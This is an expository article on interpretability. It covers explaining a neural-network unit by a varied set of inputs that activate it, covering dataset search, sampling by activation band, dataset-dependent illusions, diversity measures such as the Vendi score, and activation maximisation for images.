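# Explaining a neuron by a diverse set of inputs it prefers, and extracting concepts from that set

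## Explaining a neuron by a set of inputs it prefers

Explanation by example is a technique in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic automatically, and nobody assigns a meaning to the quantities that the inner layers compute. To find out what one of those quantities responds to, a researcher collects varied inputs that make it large and presents the collection as the explanation.

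The technique has a precedent in physiology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used an electrode to record the responses of single nerve cells while presenting a series of stimuli. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020, first released in 2019) point out that the experiment can be repeated on an artificial network by feeding it data and recording one neuron's response. They also argue that a diverse set of examples is a reasonable way to describe what the neuron prefers.

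### Units, activations and preferred inputs

A unit is any single quantity, measured inside a network, whose behaviour someone wants to explain. The most familiar kind is the neuron. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component of the network. One layer of BERT base, an early language model, has 768 neurons. A unit can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A language model computes a separate activation at every word or word fragment, so a researcher can see where in a sentence a unit responds. Here, "preferred" means only that an input's activation lies above a stated threshold or within a stated range.

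Each unit in the last layer of CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes, stands for one class. Unit 981 stands for "volcano". Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán generated pictures that activate this unit at several levels. Volcanoes appeared at both the highest and the lowest level, with much more lava and smoke at the highest. Some pictures that activated the unit contained no volcano, only lava flowing through water. A unit's facets are the visibly different kinds of input that activate it, such as an erupting mountain and a stream of lava.

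Text units can be harder to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page). Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several concepts with no apparent connection. Image networks have polysemantic units too. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody has found a feature that the cats and the cars share. There is no sharp distinction between a facet and a separate concept, because it depends on what the observer already regards as related.

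A common response to polysemantic neurons is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active components, called features, from a large set. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) describe it as a proposed way to replace neurons that mix unrelated concepts with components that people can interpret more easily. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences, one for legal language and one for Hebrew text. Researchers still have to work out what each feature responds to, and they often do this by scanning a large body of text and keeping the passages that activate the feature most.

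### The proposal

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán concede at the start of their discussion that the goal of understanding what a neuron represents "is not a well defined problem". A neuron might represent a specific concept that humans find very hard to grasp, or it might represent nothing much alone, in which case a group of neurons would be the right thing to study. They add that some neurons' preferred inputs do match an intuitive concept, and cite their volcano and monastery units. These examples give weaker support than they seem to, because both units are in the last layer, where training tied each one to a class that people had already named. Units deeper inside the network have no such label to compare an explanation with.

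They therefore propose to characterise a neuron by a diverse set of examples, which they compare to how people sometimes explain a subjective concept to each other. For example, someone who cannot define "cosy" can still point to a kitchen, a jumper and a small pub, and the listener usually gets the idea. The comparison takes up one sentence, and most of the rest of the paper describes a procedure for generating hundreds of natural-looking images that activate the neuron within a chosen range.

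They also suggest that data analysis might extract specific concepts from the set of examples, but they did not try this in the 2020 version of the paper. In their experiments, a person looks at the generated pictures and identifies what they have in common. The only statistic they report about the pictures is how far apart they are, as a measure of diversity.

### What examples carry, and what they leave open

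The usual alternative to a set of examples is a short description of the concept a unit represents, such as "Hebrew text" or "volcanoes". Language models now write many of these descriptions. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* that a description can express only concepts the describer has words for, whereas an example "only needs to instantiate the concept". If a unit responds to a visual pattern that no language has a name for, no description will fit it well, but a picture containing the pattern will still activate it.

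An example is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the network can run it through and read off the neuron's activation. A description needs a further judge, human or machine, to decide whether it is right, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether machine-written descriptions reflect the network under study or the describer's own knowledge.

This check shows that an input activates the unit, but not which property of the input is responsible. The same difficulty arises in word learning. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a child who hears the word "dog" while a Dalmatian named Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, mammals, Max himself, spotted things, running things or the front half of a dog. A photograph that activates a unit is just as ambiguous, and the unit may also be responding to the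 colour of the background or the angle of the camera. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán likewise note that real images are full of irrelevant content, with no indication of which part activates the neuron. For text, De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that the best passages in a collection may activate a unit only weakly, or may activate it incidentally while being about something else.

According to Sajjad and colleagues, inferring a unit's concept by looking at its activations is qualitative and subjective, takes too much human labour to cover a whole network, and works badly for neurons with several roles. If the examples don't settle whether a guess is right, a researcher can test it by giving the network any new input and measuring the result.

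### Why the examples should vary

More examples narrow down the possible explanations of a neuron, but how much depends on which examples they are. Psychologists who study concept learning have an exact account of this.

Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 pictures of animals. Of these, 100 show dogs, and 10 of the dogs are spaniels. A learner knows that some concept is either "spaniels", "dogs" or "animals", and at the start finds the three equally likely. The learner then sees a few examples of the concept. If a hypothesis fails to cover one of them, it drops out. The learner weights each surviving hypothesis by

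(1 / size)ⁿ,

where "size" is the number of pictures the hypothesis covers and n is the number of examples. The reason for the formula is simple. If somebody picks one picture at random from a concept with 10 members, each member has a chance of 1 in 10, and for a concept with 100 members the chance is 1 in 100. For n independent picks the chances multiply. Xu and Tenenbaum call the result the size principle: among hypotheses that fit, the smaller one gains, and its lead grows exponentially with the number of examples.

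After three spaniels, the weights are 1/1,000 for "spaniels", 1/1,000,000 for "dogs" and 1/1,000,000,000 for "animals". Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the table.

| Examples shown | "Spaniels" (10) | "Dogs" (100) | "Animals" (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spaniel | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Three spaniels | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| A spaniel, a poodle and a terrier | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

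Three spaniels are consistent with all three hypotheses, but they leave little doubt that the right one is "spaniels", because three random draws from a hundred assorted dogs would be unlikely to all be spaniels. The spaniel, the poodle and the terrier rule out "spaniels". They also favour "dogs" over "animals" by a thousand to one, because three random draws from a thousand animals would be unlikely to all be dogs. The learner can tell where the boundary lies because the examples vary in breed but are all dogs.

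People behave much like this. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students pictures of objects with an invented name, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 further objects. The results are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, participants extended the word to 76% of the other objects of the same everyday kind (other dogs). After three examples of the same narrow type, such as three Dalmatians, they extended it to only 16%. After three different members of the everyday kind, they extended it to 91%, and chose only 4% of the objects outside that kind.

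The single-example result does not match the table, where one spaniel already gives "spaniels" 90%, because the two start from different probabilities. The table treats the hypotheses as equally likely at the start, while people may well expect a new word to name a mid-sized, distinctive kind such as dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum build expectations of this sort into their model. A learner needs such expectations to generalise. If it gave every possible set of pictures the same starting probability, it would always end up favouring the set that contains exactly the examples seen. But these expectations can mislead someone interpreting a unit. People have reasons to coin words for mid-sized, distinctive kinds, but training need not produce units that match those kinds. A viewer interprets an example set using familiar human concepts, and if the unit's own concept is not among them, the viewer will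 settle on the closest familiar one.

Related research examines how far people extend a property rather than a name. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, trace it to work by Osherson and colleagues in 1990. People who learn that lions and cows share some biological property are more willing to conclude that all mammals have it than people who learn the same about lions and tigers. Osherson and colleagues explained this by coverage, meaning that lions and cows together resemble more of the mammals than lions and tigers do. In a review of the field, Heit (2000) lists diversity among the factors that strengthen such inferences, but adds that the evidence for children is mixed and that too much diversity may not help even adults.

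### Where the analogy strains

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random draw from the concept. A unit's strongest inputs come from the extreme end of the scale instead, which can make the inference wrong. If a unit responds to all 100 dogs in the collection, but slightly more to dogs with long, floppy ears, its three strongest pictures may well all be spaniels. The size principle then wrongly favours "spaniels" over "dogs" by a thousand to one, because three spaniels would be unlikely in a random draw from the dogs, even though they are likely among this unit's three strongest pictures.

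Something similar may hold for a real unit. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán generated pictures for a unit in the middle of CaffeNet that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. Most of the pictures with activations between 170 and 200 showed human faces, while those with activations between 260 and 300 showed the faces of furry dogs. Someone who saw only the second group could reasonably call this a dog unit. Activation maximisation, which adjusts an image step by step to raise the activation, makes this problem worse. Real photographs seldom reach such high activations, so the images it produces may be very unlike the network's normal inputs. This is one reason to state the range of activations used and to look at more than one range.

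How the examples were chosen also affects what people conclude from them. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 184 participants. One group read that the examples had been picked deliberately to illustrate the variety of living things with some property. The other group read that a student had opened a book at random pages and noted the first living things on them, whether or not they had the property. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that a whole category had the property. Averaged over both groups, diverse examples produced higher ratings than similar ones (5.08 against 4.48), but the gap was larger in the group told that the examples were picked deliberately. Bayesian theory predicts this larger gap, because if the student happened to land on three spaniels, the size of a hypothesis doesn't affect how well the examples support it, and "spaniels", "dogs" and "animals"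 all stay at a probability of one third.

These differences between people and procedures should not be overstated. Around 30% of participants in the deliberate-selection group showed little or no effect of diversity. In related work on word learning, Xu and Tenenbaum reported that learners generalise much more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher supplies the example. Lewis and Frank repeated that study in five experiments and found the same effect, but smaller.

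Suppose a researcher takes every picture that activates a neuron above a moderate threshold and picks the three that differ most from one another. If the neuron responds to dogs in general, the three will show different breeds. If all three show spaniels, then probably only spaniels passed the threshold. Choosing varied pictures therefore restores much of the viewer's ability to infer what the neuron responds to, which is lost when the set contains only the strongest inputs. This works only if the original pool included other dogs and the viewer knows how the researcher selected the pictures, so an example set should come with a description of the selection method.

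The other assumption is that there is one concept to find. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that a word maps onto exactly one set of things, and Hayes and colleagues leave combinations of categories out of their worked case. This assumption is often false for units. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, although some of those patterns may have been related.

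A varied set of pictures can mislead a viewer when a unit responds to two narrow concepts, because the mixture looks the same as one broad concept. For example, we could add 10 pictures of trucks and 990 pictures of other objects to the collection, so that it holds 2,000 pictures of "things". If a unit responds to spaniels and to trucks, and a viewer sees two pictures of each, the viewer will conclude with complete confidence that the unit responds to practically anything, because "things" is the only single concept that covers all four pictures.

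Allowing combinations makes "spaniels or trucks" a candidate. It covers 20 pictures, so after four examples it beats "things" by (2,000/20)⁴, or a hundred million to one. But the set of just those four pictures is then a candidate too, and it beats "spaniels or trucks" by (20/4)⁴, or 625 to one. We therefore need a limit on the number of concepts that doesn't come from the examples, such as a preference for a small number of coherent groups. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons in language models, starts from this idea and treats the texts that activate a neuron as a mixture of one or more components, each standing for a distinct concept.

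To explain a neuron this way, a researcher finds or generates inputs that activate it to a known degree, chooses a varied set from them, and sorts that set into groups so that unrelated concepts stay apart. The researcher then describes what the inputs in each group share and tests each description on inputs that weren't used to write it.

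## Collecting real inputs and choosing a varied set

A researcher can find inputs that activate a unit by searching an existing dataset. The results are real photographs or passages of text, but they are limited to what the dataset contains.

### Searching a dataset

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source program called Delphi that runs such searches for sparse autoencoder features. They took 10 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or word fragment), split it into 256-token passages, and ran each passage through a language model, recording every feature's activation at every token. For each feature, they selected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active. A second language model read these excerpts and described what they had in common.

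A text unit has one activation per token, so ranking whole excerpts requires a single score for each. Scoring by the highest activation finds excerpts where the unit reacts sharply to one word, while scoring by the average favours excerpts where it stays active throughout. The researcher sorts the excerpts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Datasets contain a lot of repetition. Web pages share menus, legal notices and quotations, and photo collections often hold several shots of one scene, so a unit's ten strongest inputs may be ten copies of the same thing. To prevent copies from taking the place of other inputs, the researcher must keep only the strongest excerpt from each document and then delete near-copies before choosing the final ten.

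The next step is to mark where in each input the unit was active. Delphi puts double angle brackets around the active words and lists their activations after the excerpt. In many image networks, a unit computes a separate activation for each region of the picture, so the researcher can outline the region with the highest value. The cause of the activation may be elsewhere in the input. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, describes a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", in a July 2024 blog post about an earlier version of the work. Someone who saw only the marked word would misinterpret this feature, so the excerpt has to include the surrounding words.

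Every unit has ten inputs that activate it most, even if it responds about equally to everything. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a method for image networks, therefore also compares each activation with the unit's median and treats a low ratio as a sign that the unit has no clear preference. Moving the cut-off for this ratio between 4 and 12 hardly changed the quality of the interpretations on one standard image network, so the exact value may not matter much.

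Some units have few examples or none in a given dataset. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of a layer's features never activated in the 10 million tokens, and 30% activated fewer than 200 times. With the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. A feature without examples may respond only to text that the dataset lacks. Missing examples also affect comparisons between features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) searched small samples of text for examples of 300 features. They found at least one example for 258 features in the Pile but for only 215 in Wikipedia. Only 143 features had at least ten examples in the Pile.

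### Which activation levels to sample

A common feature may be active in thousands of excerpts, at levels from barely above zero to its maximum. Taking the top k means keeping the k strongest, often ten. Sampling across bands means sorting the activating excerpts into groups by strength, such as ten groups of equal size, and drawing the same number from each. A researcher can also set a high minimum strength and spread the choices above it, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does with 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%. Similarly, MaxAct*, a baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025), draws 15 excerpts at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest.

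Paulo and colleagues tested some of these choices on more than 500 features. They varied how they picked the excerpts, had a language model write a description from each selection, and scored the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, another language model, the judge, uses the description to predict which new excerpts activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, some words in the excerpts are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding test uses a small model to measure how closely each excerpt resembles the description. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the median scores.

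| How the examples were picked | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| At random from all activating excerpts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equally from bands | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Taking only the strongest excerpts did slightly worse on detection and fuzzing, and slightly better on the embedding test. These differences are small compared with the differences between features. With band sampling, the middle half of the features had detection scores from 0.64 to 0.85. Random sampling and band sampling scored about the same, as expected, because a random draw of 40 excerpts takes about four from each of ten equal bands.

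The test also favoured descriptions written from the broader samples, because the judge's activating excerpts came from the same mixture, drawn equally from all ten bands. EleutherAI made this point about its own earlier experiment on GPT-2 features, in which samples from the whole range also beat the strongest excerpts. But testing only on the strongest excerpts would be worse, because it would hide a description's failures at lower activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier studies with human raters for this reason.

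A feature studied by Paulo and colleagues shows what a description can miss when it is based only on the strongest excerpts. Those excerpts were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, as in chemistry or data processing. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description written from the whole range scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the one written from the strongest excerpts, which missed that the feature responds partly to a string of letters.

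For the other feature, by contrast, the strongest excerpts led to a better explanation than the random sample. From the strongest excerpts, the language model described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and this scored 0.89. From the random sample, it produced a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, which scored only 0.54 because the weaker excerpts hid the pattern that was clear in the strongest ones.

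A high percentile range is a compromise between these. It gives more variety than the top ten and avoids the weakest activations, but it would still miss "Buffy" if that word activates the feature only weakly. The researcher also has to state what the percentages refer to. If a feature is active in 0.2% of all excerpts, it is inactive in four fifths of the "top 1%".

Examples from either end of the activation range can mislead, so it makes sense to show the strongest examples and a sample from lower bands separately, along with their activations. A reader can then see whether the concept stays the same as the activation falls. Mixing the two groups in one list risks the same confusion as in the food case.

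More examples help up to a point. When Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model 10, 20, 40 or 60 excerpts, the median detection scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73. According to *Circuit Insights*, earlier work had suggested that using more than five to ten of the strongest excerpts adds little. The number at which scores level off may depend on the describing model, and is probably lower for people.

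### Different datasets, different concepts

Sampling the whole range of activations doesn't help if the dataset is narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this with the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the last layer's neurons at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence.

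For example, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 look like good evidence for a different concept in each of three datasets, and the three concepts have nothing obvious in common. Among the Quora questions, the strongest sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or talks about a football stadium. In the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

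To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The sets came from 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random draws of sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not whether its sentences were the ones that most activated a neuron or direction, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were mostly real. But they depended on the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

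The random directions produced patterns 82% of the time, about as often as the neurons did. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons would probably have produced one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that each dataset covers its own narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset most sentences came from. Another is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. The evidence for this is weaker. On a 0-to-1 measure of how tightly the most strongly activating sentences cluster, sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is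 in the expected direction, but both values are low. The last explanation is that people see patterns too easily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Some concepts therefore hold across datasets, but a researcher can't identify them from the top ten sentences of one dataset.

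The experiment used one small model, mainly its last layer, and recorded one number per neuron for each sentence. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same result. Sparse autoencoder features, or neurons that respond to individual words, may give better results, and later researchers have had to check this themselves.

The paper's main advice was to test an interpretation on several datasets. Later work often uses one large mixed collection instead. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports searching the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and counting how many of them contributed to each neuron's strongest prompts. Each set of prompts came from at least two datasets. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing, though according to the 2024 paper, the illusion could remain if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

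Mixing datasets and taking the top ten inputs can bring the problem back. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the activation ranges of the ten strongest sentences overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher activations than all ten from the other. The top ten from those two datasets combined would therefore have come from only one of them, with no sign that a second pattern existed. It is safer to take the strongest inputs from each dataset separately and compare them.

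The choice of dataset seems to matter less, on average, between two broad collections of web text. Paulo and colleagues obtained median detection scores of 0.74 with one and 0.76 with the other. Individual features can still change a lot when the average does not, and scores also vary with the random draw of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the dataset's name, size and subject matter, the number of examples, the exact selection rule (such as "top-10 from a pool of 100"), and the number of independent draws.

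### Picking a few inputs from many

The search may return a thousand inputs that activate the unit above the chosen threshold, but a person can look at perhaps a dozen. To choose a varied dozen, a program needs a measure of how similar two inputs are. This measure usually comes from comparing the inputs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by another network so that similar inputs get nearby lists.

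Greedy farthest-point selection is a simple way to use these distances:

1. Start with one input, for example the one with the highest activation.
2. For every input still in the pool, find the distance to the nearest input already chosen.
3. Choose the input for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is full.

The method avoids near-copies, since a copy of a chosen input has distance zero from it. Its weakness is that it chooses oddities early, such as a mislabelled photograph or a garbled page, because they are unlike everything else.

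Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are all the inputs in the pool, and the aim is for each of them to resemble some chosen input. For a chosen set S, the method adds up, over every input i in the pool, its similarity to the closest member of S:

F(S) = Σᵢ max sim(i, j), with j ranging over S.

A greedy program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that raises F the most.

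Suppose a pool has 60 spaniels, 39 terriers and one truck. Two pictures of the same kind have similarity 1, a spaniel and a terrier have 0.5, and a dog and a truck have 0. Facility location picks a spaniel first, which gives F = 60 + 39 × 0.5 = 79.5. Adding a terrier would raise F by 19.5 and adding the truck would raise it by 1, so it picks a terrier second. If farthest-point selection also starts with a spaniel, it picks the truck second, because the truck is at distance 1 from the spaniel and the terriers are at distance 0.5.

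The better pair depends on why the truck is in the pool. If the truck picture activates the unit because of a dog in the passenger seat, the spaniel and the terrier explain the unit better. If the unit also responds to trucks, facility location has left out a second concept because it was rare in the dataset. With three pictures allowed, both methods choose one of each kind. This is a reason to pick a few more examples than seem necessary, and to check the oddest ones by hand.

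The best recent evidence on facility location comes from a neighbouring problem. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, wanted to explain a language model's output by showing a few documents from its training data. Existing methods estimate how much each training document influenced the output and show the highest-ranked ones, which are often outliers or near-repeats of each other. Schoenegger and Roth took the 100 highest-ranked documents and chose from those by a mixture of influence and coverage. At each step their program picks the document with the largest value of

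(Δ + 1)^λ / c^(1−λ),

where Δ is the rise in F and c is a cost that is low for influential documents. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain ranking, and setting it to 1 considers only coverage.

Each selection's score measures how well a weighted average of its documents' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output to be explained. A document's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. A score of zero decibels means the selection does no better than using no documents, and each 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

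The ten documents ranked highest by two popular methods of estimating influence scored −22.9 and −22.3. Choosing ten for coverage alone improved the scores to −19.5 and −19.3, but ten random documents scored −2.6, so better selection could not make up for an unsuitable ranking. A simpler ranking by shared words did much better, with its top ten scoring 22.2. Balancing that ranking equally with coverage raised the score to 30.0, while coverage alone scored 15.5.

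These results concern influential training documents, not inputs that activate a neuron, and no people judged the explanations. They still suggest that coverage works best when combined with a good measure of relevance. Relevance is easier to measure for a neuron, because its activation can be measured directly rather than estimated. The researcher still has to decide how much activation to give up for variety.

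### Measuring variety

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán reported how far apart their generated pictures were, but this statistic can be a misleading measure of variety. If inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, it can be higher for the set 0, 0, 1, 1 than for the set 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. Most people would call the second set more varied, because the first consists of two inputs and their copies.

Suppose we add up the squared distances between all six pairs in each set. In the first set, four pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the total is 4. In the second set, three pairs are at distance 1/3, two at 2/3 and one at 1, so the total is 3/9 + 8/9 + 1, or about 2.2. A program that maximises this total would choose the set with duplicates. It would make the same choice using plain distances, which add up to 4 for the first set and about 3.3 for the second.

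*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows the same effect in two dimensions. Sixteen points in a unit square have the greatest possible average distance, 0.91, when four are stacked in each corner, while an even grid of sixteen averages 0.71. Maximising average distance pushes the points to the edge and leaves the middle empty. For a unit, this could produce a set of only extreme cases, each repeated several times.

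The Vendi score is a popular alternative, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biodiversity. It estimates how many really different items a set contains. For n items, the calculation starts with a table of n rows and n columns that holds the similarity of every pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this matrix are n numbers that add up to 1, and they show how the set's variety is divided among independent directions. The score is

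exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. Four items with nothing in common have four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4. Four identical items have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, which gives a score of 1. Two pairs of duplicates that have nothing in common have the eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. The copies add nothing.

The table applies several measures to the two sets on the line. For the Vendi score, similarity is 1 minus distance. The last row, based on facility location, takes a pool of points that fills the line evenly and averages the distance from each one to the nearest chosen point, so lower is better.

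| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | Set it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared distances | 4 | 2.2 | Duplicates |
| Smallest distance between two members | 0 | 0.33 | Even spacing |
| Vendi score | 2 | 2.7 | Even spacing |
| Average distance from the pool | 0.25 | 0.08 | Even spacing |

The measures that prefer even spacing also have faults. The smallest distance is zero whenever a set contains a duplicate, however varied the other members are. The distance from the pool depends on which inputs the pool contains. If they all lay at 0 or 1, the set 0, 0, 1, 1 would represent them perfectly. The Vendi score can fall when it should rise. When Mironov and Prokhorenkova moved one of three points on a circle further from the other two, the score dropped from 1.941 to 1.916.

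The Vendi score also gives little weight to rare items. Nine copies of one picture and a single unrelated picture score about 1.4, although they show two different things. This matters for a unit with a rare second concept. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants with an adjustable setting called the order. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. The same ten pictures score about 1.9 at order 0.1 and 1.1 at infinite order, which is best for detecting duplicates.

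Mironov and Prokhorenkova list three properties of a good diversity measure. It should rise whenever two items move further apart or a new item replaces a duplicate, and it should not jump after a tiny change. None of the 14 existing measures they examined has all three properties. They constructed two that do, but computing time grows too fast with the number of items for either to be practical for large collections. Example sets are small, though, and they note that such measures could still be usable for around a hundred items.

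The result of any variety measure depends on the embedding used to compare the inputs. If a unit responds to pictures taken from above and the embedding groups pictures by subject, the program will choose varied subjects, such as a street, a plate of food and a sleeping cat, and the shared viewpoint will stand out. If the unit responds to dogs and the embedding mostly reflects background colour, the program may choose a dozen pictures of spaniels on carpets of different colours and score the set as highly varied.

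## Generating varied images by optimisation

A researcher can generate new inputs that activate a unit instead of searching a dataset for them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that many informative images may be missing from any dataset, because the space of possible images is vast. Also, if nearly every bird in a dataset is sitting on a branch, looking at more of its photographs won't settle whether a unit responds to birds or to branches. Optimising an image from scratch to raise the unit's activation favours adding a branch only if the branch increases that activation.

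### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the standard way of building such an image:

1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Run it through the trained network and compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change would raise the unit's activation.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
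4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation hardly increases any more.

In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where xₜ is the image after t steps, a is the unit's activation and ε is the step size. Training a network also involves following a gradient, but there the network's parameters change and the images stay fixed. Here it is the other way round.

On a modern image network, this procedure alone usually produces an image that looks like noise. An image for CaffeNet consists of about 155,000 numbers, and the procedure can change each one independently. Many small changes that form no recognisable shape can together produce a very high activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, write that nobody fully understands why these patterns form. They suspect that the layers that shrink the image are partly responsible, because these layers leave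 a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers therefore add constraints. They may penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger constraint is to allow only images that a second network can generate. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from no constraint, which gives noise, to searching a dataset, which gives real images with their misleading correlations. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but also more likely to contain things the unit doesn't respond to.

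A separate problem is that repeated runs tend to give the same image. Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random starting images per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images. Most of a unit's starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, and they took it to mean that a single pattern characterises a unit well.

A unit can respond to many different images even when activation maximisation produces only one. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain this with two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, but only if the dark and light bands fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to such stripes wherever the bands fall. In a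 realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but one position produces a slightly stronger response than the rest. Activation maximisation tends to end at that position, and the resulting image looks just like the one for a simple cell. When Cadena and colleagues generated six images for their model cell, four ended at this same position.

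### Starting from groups of real images

The first remedies used real photographs to steer each run towards a different facet. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) clustered the training photographs of one class, such as oranges or pool tables, by their activations in the layer before the output, then generated one image per cluster. During each run, only the units that were active at the cluster's centre could influence the pixels. The images for a class differed in scale, angle, colour and content.

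Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, changed the starting image instead. For a unit that represents a class, they took about 1,300 training photographs of the class and recorded 4,096 activations from a late layer for each photograph. They used these activations to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and started activation maximisation from the blurry result.

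For the "grocery store" unit, the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Units inside the network have no class of their own, so their clusters came from the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on the facets became increasingly different. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a blend of a scuba diver and a turtle. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the unit may respond to anything underwater. Alternatively, the clusters may have been too coarse to separate several concepts. Further tests didn't settle which explanation was right.

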